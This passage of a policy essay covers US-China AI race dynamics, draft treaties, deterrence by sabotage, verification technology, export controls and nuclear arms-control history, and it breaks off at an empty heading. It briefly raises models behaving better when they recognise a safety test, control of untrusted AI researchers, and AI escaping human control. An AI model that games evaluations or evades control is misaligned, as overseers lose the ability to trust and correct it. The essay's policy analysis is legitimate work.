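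If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would prefer to take bigger risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 per cent. Reducing hostility can therefore make a race much safer even if nobody agrees to stop.

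Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and one another's abilities. This conflicts with diplomats' usual assumption that openness helps. A government may become more reckless if it learns that a rival is close behind, but should become less so if it has proof that the rival has stopped. Sharing information about how capable each side's models are, without limiting those models, could do more harm than good.

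### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed public plan for stopping the race comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the text of a possible treaty, with a commentary on each article. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

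The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the rules up to date, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days, or longer with the council's approval.

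The limits apply mainly to the amount of compute used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

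The ceiling is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. Some older models exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a safety margin, and point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 likewise required countries to scrap warships they already had.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to carry out 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

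A limit on compute alone would soon stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 8.1 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore bans research that would make AI training more efficient, and provides for officials to interview AI researchers and track where they work.

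Under the draft agreement, states that joined would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls, then sanctions and visa bans, and members could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The agreement could start with small measures to build confidence and expand in stages. Scher and colleagues admitted that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

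Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes halting it. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. The first reason is weaker against this draft than against a pause by one country, since China would have to stop too. The real disagreement is about whether companies can build it safely. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make advanced AI safe in a few extra years, a halt of several decades would let many people die whom better medicine could have saved.

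A related criticism is that a short pause would be enough if AI did most of the safety research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued in 2024 for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for a very cautious developer, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble because the first systems able to do the research might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to rely on.

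The draft also has problems that don't depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Paris would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors, which France would surely resent. Surprise inspections need consensus in a council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. To make up for this, the draft permits the spying that the two countries already do on each other.

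The plan's biggest weakness may be its age. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that AI progress would make it less effective. They wrote that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A year later, AI companies report that their models are doing a growing share of that work. A treaty that stopped all large training runs but left those models running in private data centres would fail to address much of the danger its drafters had in mind.

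### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrent that needs no treaty. It argues that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

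A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or computers, and finally bomb the building. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already in this position, even if they had not realised it. They wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. Besides deterrence, their strategy included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening the country's economy and armed forces, for example by making more chips at home.

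In the simple game, the threat of sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage would cut that reward from 4 to 1. Racing alone would then be worth 4 − 3q, where q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, and this is less than the 3 points for joint restraint when q is above one third. So the threat could restrain even a government that sees no danger in AI itself. But it would have to be credible, and the rival would have to know that there was something to attack.

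Critics have focused on those two conditions. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubted that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone, and risk war with a nuclear-armed rival. A president might well hesitate to do that, and a rival who expected hesitation would continue the project. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and start again.

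Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a software breakthrough might leave no trace that a satellite or spy could find, so a rival could miss the project that mattered or attack a harmless one by mistake. Recursive self-improvement makes detection harder, because from outside, a data centre where AI is designing its successor looks much like one answering customers' questions. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal had to change before it could meet the usual conditions for deterrence. For instance, both sides would need to recognise the same red line and notice in time when someone was about to cross it.

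Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not have to be perfect to be useful, and that a government that fears its rival's AI will think about sabotage whether or not anyone has written a doctrine for it. This is a fair description of how states behave, but MAIM is riskier as a policy than its supporters suggest, because a single misjudged attack could start the kind of war the policy is meant to prevent.

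In practice the two plans overlap, because under either one a government would need to know, within weeks, what a rival's chips were doing. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a small number of declared sites, partly because such sites are easier to watch, and to strike if the agreement breaks down. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to see into each other's data centres so that nobody attacks by mistake.

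## Checking that a rival keeps its word

An interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if its risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if Americans did. "Does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" he asked. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange. To answer his question, a government would need verification, which is a way for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it.

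Governments use verification to detect breaches and enforcement to respond to them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all require developers to report on their own models, but says these reports do not replace outside checks.

### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

An agreement on AI could set rules about chips, training runs, safety tests or uses. Rules about the number and location of chips would be the easiest to check, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

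The size of a training run is harder to check, because nobody can see the computation. But the number of chips at a site limits how much computation it can do in a month, whatever its owner says.

Safety tests leave almost no trace outside the computer, but the developer wants to prove that it ran them, so it has a reason to cooperate with inspectors. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and that recognising the test did not make it behave better.

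A developer's claims about how it uses its chips are the hardest to check, because the same chips can train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. To show that the chips were not used for anything forbidden, a government would have to account for every hour of their use.

This order applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Proving that a country has no hidden chips may be hardest of all, at least when the hidden groups are small.

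*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch a violation 95 per cent of the time in three of the tasks but only 20 per cent in the fourth, a sensible cheat would choose the fourth, and the whole system would catch that cheat only about 20 per cent of the time.

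### Registers of chips

A chip register works much like a car register. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and records the buyer. The buyer declares which building the chip is in and reports moving, selling or scrapping it. Inspectors then visit, choose some serial numbers at random and look for those chips.

Inspectors don't need to check many chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors check for n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1 per cent are missing, checking for 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance. The chance is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 300,000.

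*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could already track new chips in a register because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the final packaging of advanced AI chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's chip factories would also have to take part, so the register would need Beijing's consent.

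Older chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for many of the rest but leave around a million untraced. Those chips probably belong to many owners, most of them honest.

Inspectors can also check a chip's location without visiting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one method, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, counting travel both ways, must be within 200 kilometres of it. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. Inspectors could not use this method to distinguish a chip in Singapore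 from one in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, and the method fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key to another machine. The paper suggests that the United States use its export controls to test such methods, which a later treaty could adopt.

### Satellites and electricity records

Analysts can look for a country's data centres in satellite images without its permission. They use the cooling equipment they see to estimate how much heat a building gives off, and roughly how many chips would produce that heat. They can then compare the result with what the country has declared.

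Finding data centres in images works well above about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers, which is unusual for such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images but missed all four smaller ones.

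That result applies to sites nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt figure also comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation. They may find the right building using satellite images or electricity bills, but they can't determine from either what its computers are doing.

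### Inspectors and recording devices

Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Inspectors can count chips, look for unexplained cables, seal equipment and install cameras. They can also confirm that a building's power is off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. A complete halt is therefore easier to check than the slowdown Amodei wants, in which the chips would keep running under rules.

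To check such rules, inspectors would need devices that record what the chips do. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. A device on the cables between the chips copies the data that passes through and reduces it to a short code, like a fingerprint. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches.
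2. The developer declares what work the chips did and keeps the full records.
3. Inspectors choose parts of that work at random.
4. The developer sends the records for those parts to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
5. Computers there check the records against the fingerprints, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and report only whether it passed.

Baker and colleagues would add power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Inspectors could also use the neutral computers to repeat some of the work and check that the results match. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they do the same calculation, so inspectors have to allow for small differences. A cheat could try to hide within that allowance.

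The AI chips could instead do the recording themselves. Some recent Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Britain's AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. China would also have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They estimate that new features inside chips would take several years to spread, while separate devices might need only several months of concentrated work. Older factories could make these devices, possibly with both countries watching.

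These tools are still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the treaty proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, but does not address undeclared chips.

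Two companies have begun trials. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that records and repeats the work of a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo is describing its own product and gives no results yet. Lucid Computing has fitted its devices to racks of chips and lets a government-funded team try to defeat them and publish its findings, including failures. A rack holds a few dozen chips, and a frontier data centre may have thousands of racks.

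### People who would know

Governments could set up whistleblower schemes without new technology. Staff would need a private way to report to the inspectors, a reward, and protection from their own government, which may have ordered the cheating. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and compare their answers.

Whistleblowing schemes work better when more people know the secret. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. Loyalty or fear would lower both figures. As AI does more of the research, a company will need fewer people to run a secret project, so whistleblowing will probably become less reliable just as recursive self-improvement becomes a greater worry.

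Intelligence agencies already collect this kind of information without asking permission. But other countries may not believe an accusation if the accuser won't reveal its evidence.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has new chips, and where | Governments could start now | Chips sold before it began |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 megawatts | In use | Small sites; what any site is doing |
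| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Usable with the power company's help | Whether the user is running AI |
| Inspectors | How many chips there are, and whether they are off | Familiar from arms control | What the chips compute |
| Recording devices | What declared chips computed | Small trials | Undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Governments could start now | Secrets that few people share |

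Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They judged this despite assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding hidden chips, which they consider the part of verification most likely to fail. The two views are compatible, since inspectors must find chips before they can check what those chips compute.

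### A run of 10^27 operations

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two of them set the limit at 10^27 operations. An H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run at the limit would take 2.5 × 10^12 seconds of one chip's time. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The run would therefore need

2.5 × 10^12 / 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 290,000 chips

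for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would use about 400 megawatts.

Nearly every method above would detect a project this big. It would use 1.4 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips and 40 times as much power as the smallest site that satellites can reliably spot, and hundreds of people would probably know about it. Inspectors would still need recording devices to show that the site was training a model rather than serving customers.

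Inspectors would also have to be quick. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could finish the run in 19 days, so monthly inspections might miss it. A rival willing to wait could instead use a quarter of the chips for 400 days, or spread the work over many smaller sites.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

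As MIRI's drafters recognised, training an equally capable model takes less compute each year. Estimates of this annual efficiency gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60 times as one estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best estimate of about ten times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

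The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how many H100s, running for 100 days, would be needed to match the model that the 10^27 run would produce today.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Power falls below 10 megawatts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 145,000 chips, 200 megawatts | 72,000 chips, 100 megawatts | 5.3 years |
| 10 times | 29,000 chips, 41 megawatts | 2,900 chips, 4 megawatts | 19 months |
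| 50 times | 5,800 chips, 8 megawatts | 116 chips, 0.2 megawatts | 11 months |

On the central estimate, satellites would stop being reliable about a year and a half after governments signed the agreement. Negotiators could lower the limit each year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty already sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size needs 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, so inspectors could not enforce the limit by satellite even today.

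The later figures in the table may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain came from two changes: a new model design called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the paper suggests very small runs may have gained only 20-fold. If so, the number of chips needed would fall more slowly as the runs got smaller. Some of the gain also comes from training new models on the output of stronger ones, which helps a cheat catch up with the best existing model but not necessarily overtake it.

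An agreement could also slow the improvement itself by restricting research, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a rule. Checking is easier because researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can do frontier work, but the small number of researchers will no longer help if AI can do the research. Research restrictions would probably be the most intrusive part of any agreement, because inspectors would have to watch what scientists work on.

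### When military and civilian technology look alike

History gives another reason for doubt. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that have both military and civilian uses, from firearms to satellites. They argue that the difficulty of designing an agreement depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

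Inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is widely used, close inspection also exposes many other secrets. States can usually cope with one of these problems, but seldom with both.

| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
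| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants that make fuel for power stations can also make it for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspections. States accepted them because seeing inside a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. The great powers limited their navies in 1922 without inspections because anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, even though warships are part of a large shipping industry.

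A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify because a spacecraft that clears debris can also disable a satellite. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies with both problems, and they expect AI to be one of them.

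They are probably right about military AI. An AI that finds flaws in an operating system so that engineers can repair them could give an attacker the same list of flaws. An inspector would have to study the model closely to tell what it was for, and might also learn how the country's weapons, banks and power grid worked. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, rating rules on AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only partly verifiable after five years of work. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about military decisions is a promise of this kind.

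The argument is weaker against a limit on training runs. That limit would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would only have to measure the size of a run, not determine who it was for, much as the naval powers measured the tonnage of ships. As long as frontier training needs hundreds of megawatts, it is fairly easy to distinguish from most other computing, which moves it out of the worst cell of the table. Better algorithms could move it back within a few years by reducing the power it needs. AI is also spreading through the economy, so each inspection could expose more sensitive information.

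Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to limit behaviour than capabilities. For instance, two governments could promise not to let AI agents attack each other's hospitals, and judge compliance by whether such attacks occur. This requires almost no inspection, but a government learns of a breach only after the harm is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for an AI that permanently escapes human control.

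### What inspection gives away

American companies lead in AI, so a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory would probably learn more than an American inspector in a Chinese one. The worst loss would be the model itself, because anyone who copied it would gain years of work. Many data centres also handle military and intelligence work. A dispute over inspection helped to defeat the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons, in 1946, even though inspectors then would have had far less to steal.

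The neutral data centre is meant to reduce this problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, while a result of "pass" or "fail" is a single bit, so even a million results would reveal very little of the model. But someone might break into the centre, which would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets. Governments can limit the damage by keeping military computing in separate buildings, and by letting inspectors check work only after a delay, when it is less sensitive.

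Inspections can also make the inspected party safer. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the Non-Proliferation Treaty to steal industrial secrets. They later realized that inspections would also show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. Similarly, if an American laboratory could prove it was not training a superintelligence, China would have less reason to sabotage the laboratory.

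In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rivals and finds that it can last as long as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating doesn't exceed the pause's benefits for either country. Exposed secrets add to that burden. So does the growth of compute, because the more chips a cheat has, the less time the other side has to respond. In Gan's calculations, a pause in which both sides also do matching safety research, and verify it, lasts until about month 25, and halving the burden of monitoring extends this to about month 32. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but cheaper and less intrusive monitoring tools would make the pause last longer.

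Any such tools must also satisfy both governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site to find out whether their instruments worked. For AI, each country could, without revealing any secrets, fit recording devices to a few racks of old chips running public models and invite the other to try to fool the devices.

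## Why rival governments hold back

Better tools for checking on each other would not be enough for the United States and China to cooperate if they preferred to compete, could not agree on who should give way first, or expected each other's promises not to last. All three problems were visible in autumn 2026, as the two governments set up their AI dialogue.

### Chips, copying and export licences

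The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, reminded exporters that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies wherever they are (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The best chip China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

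Chinese developers who could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad, for example by training a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company with a data centre there. Foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), these data centres must also identify their users, and so must foreign data centres with customers in Russia, Iran or Cuba.

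The rule was officially meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits. Those limits exist to keep the American lead in AI. Beijing has long replied that Washington defines national security too broadly in order to hold back China's development.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as an interim final rule, which an American agency can put into effect at once and revise later. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that it gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. A president could therefore relax it quickly in return for a safety agreement with China.

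American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

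The case for an agreement depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). If the official is right, Chinese companies would have less to copy during an American slowdown and would struggle to overtake American ones, which weakens Trump's main argument against slowing down. His argument is stronger if distillation is only one factor, because Chinese companies could then keep advancing on their own.

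On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

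These controls could be retaliation, a safety measure or both. They would also be useful in an agreement about dangerous models, because a ministry that licenses exports has to decide which models are too risky to send abroad. The exemption for public technology makes the controls less useful, since anyone can already download many capable Chinese models.

### Whether the talks survived

| Measure | Official reason | Next high-level contact |
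|---|---|---|
| American accusation of distillation, 8 September | Chinese companies copy American models | Trade and AI talks in New York, 20 September |
| Chinese draft export controls, 16 October | Preventing misuse, among other aims | Trade council, 13 November |
| American chip rule, 16 November | Closing a way around existing limits | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November |

None of the measures stopped the two sides from meeting. American officials had prepared for China to respond to the chip rule, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), but Xi hosted Trump three days later and they discussed AI.

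The same people are often responsible for both competition and cooperation. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, AsiaOne reported. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the AI talks. He could therefore arrange a trade between chips and safety more easily than most ministers, but Chinese officials may wonder which job he takes more seriously. He acknowledged the tension in New York nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, saying "Our interests will not always coincide," according to The Straits Times.

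Cold War rivals also negotiated while harming each other. On 8 May 1972, Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Leonid Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the first agreements limiting nuclear arms. Throughout those years, the United States and its allies embargoed technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

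The precedent of Soviet missile limits is less reassuring for AI, because an AI agreement would probably limit the same chips that the United States already denies China. The Soviet Union did not rely on American missiles when it accepted limits on its own, but China might see a limit on computing power as an addition to the existing chip restrictions.

In July 2024, Beijing also suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over a lesser dispute, American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI talks may have survived the autumn because neither government had yet given up anything in them. A request from one side for access to a laboratory will be a much better test of whether the talks can last.

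### How the Baruch Plan failed

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman of the United States and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and William Lyon Mackenzie King, declared in Washington that no nation could keep a monopoly on the atomic bomb. Their countries had worked on it together. The three leaders asked the United Nations to set up a commission to propose how to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from those that cheated.

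The three leaders wanted the commission to work in stages, each of which had to build enough confidence for the next to begin. They would not share the industrial details of atomic energy until enforceable safeguards existed.

The Soviet Union agreed to the commission, and the General Assembly created it in its first resolution, in January 1946. American advisers then concluded that inspection alone would fail, because civilian and military plants were too alike. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

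Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

Each proposal protected the country that proposed it if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.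 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Even a better order of concessions might have failed, because both governments may have cared more about being strong than about reaching an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project, so he might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

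### How far AI resembles the bomb

The argument over who should act first has already begun in AI. In August, a Chinese state-media account demanded that Washington first prove that American companies face the same safety and audit rules. Washington, meanwhile, is keeping its chip limits. An American laboratory that admitted inspectors first would risk exposing its secrets, and a Chinese company that stopped training first would fall further behind.

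No country has a monopoly on advanced AI, as the United States had on atomic bombs in 1946. The United States then had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to dismantle. In late 2026 Chinese companies were perhaps six to nine months behind American ones, and both countries had large data centres to put under limits, so they could make similar concessions at the same time. But the short lead also makes mistakes more serious. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up after Hiroshima, whereas a Chinese company that kept training during an American pause might need less than a year.

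AI also differs from nuclear weapons in what governments would have to give up. Inspectors could watch a bomb being dismantled, but a model is a file, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Gromyko's demand to destroy existing weapons first therefore has no practical equivalent in AI, and an agreement would have to deal mostly with future training and chips. A government can restart a training run after stopping it, so it risks less by stopping first than it would by destroying its weapons first.

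Private ownership complicates any agreement between rival governments. Truman's government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, but Trump would have to bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through laws, licences or contracts, and those companies and their suppliers lobby him. Former Commerce Department official Kate Koren said that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, AsiaOne reported.

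This difficulty is easy to exaggerate, though. The November rule shows that the US government can restrict, with immediate effect, where private companies send their most valuable products. Companies can also act before governments do. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside evaluators, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has to treat that as a concession to the other.

Later arms negotiators got around the 1946 dispute by carrying out inspection and disarmament at the same time. In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, let inspectors check the lists, and destroyed the missiles over three years while the inspectors watched. Each side could see what the other had done before going much further itself.

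Small steps also limit what a cheated party can lose. If a country could lose 100 units by going first in a single exchange, dividing the exchange into ten equal steps reduces the possible loss at each step to 10. Chips are easy to divide, so the United States could, for instance, license 10,000 more H200s each time China fitted recording devices to another declared data centre. Secrets are much harder, because an inspector who has learned how a laboratory trains its models can't forget it. Negotiators should therefore probably begin with chips and leave the most revealing inspections until last.

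The US and Chinese governments have already tried a simple exchange. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to companies owned by blacklisted ones, and China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Either side could have restored its limits within days, so neither had to trust the other much.

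Working in stages takes time, however. Ten steps of three months each would take 30 months, but Trump leaves office in January 2029, about 25 months after the Miami summit.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

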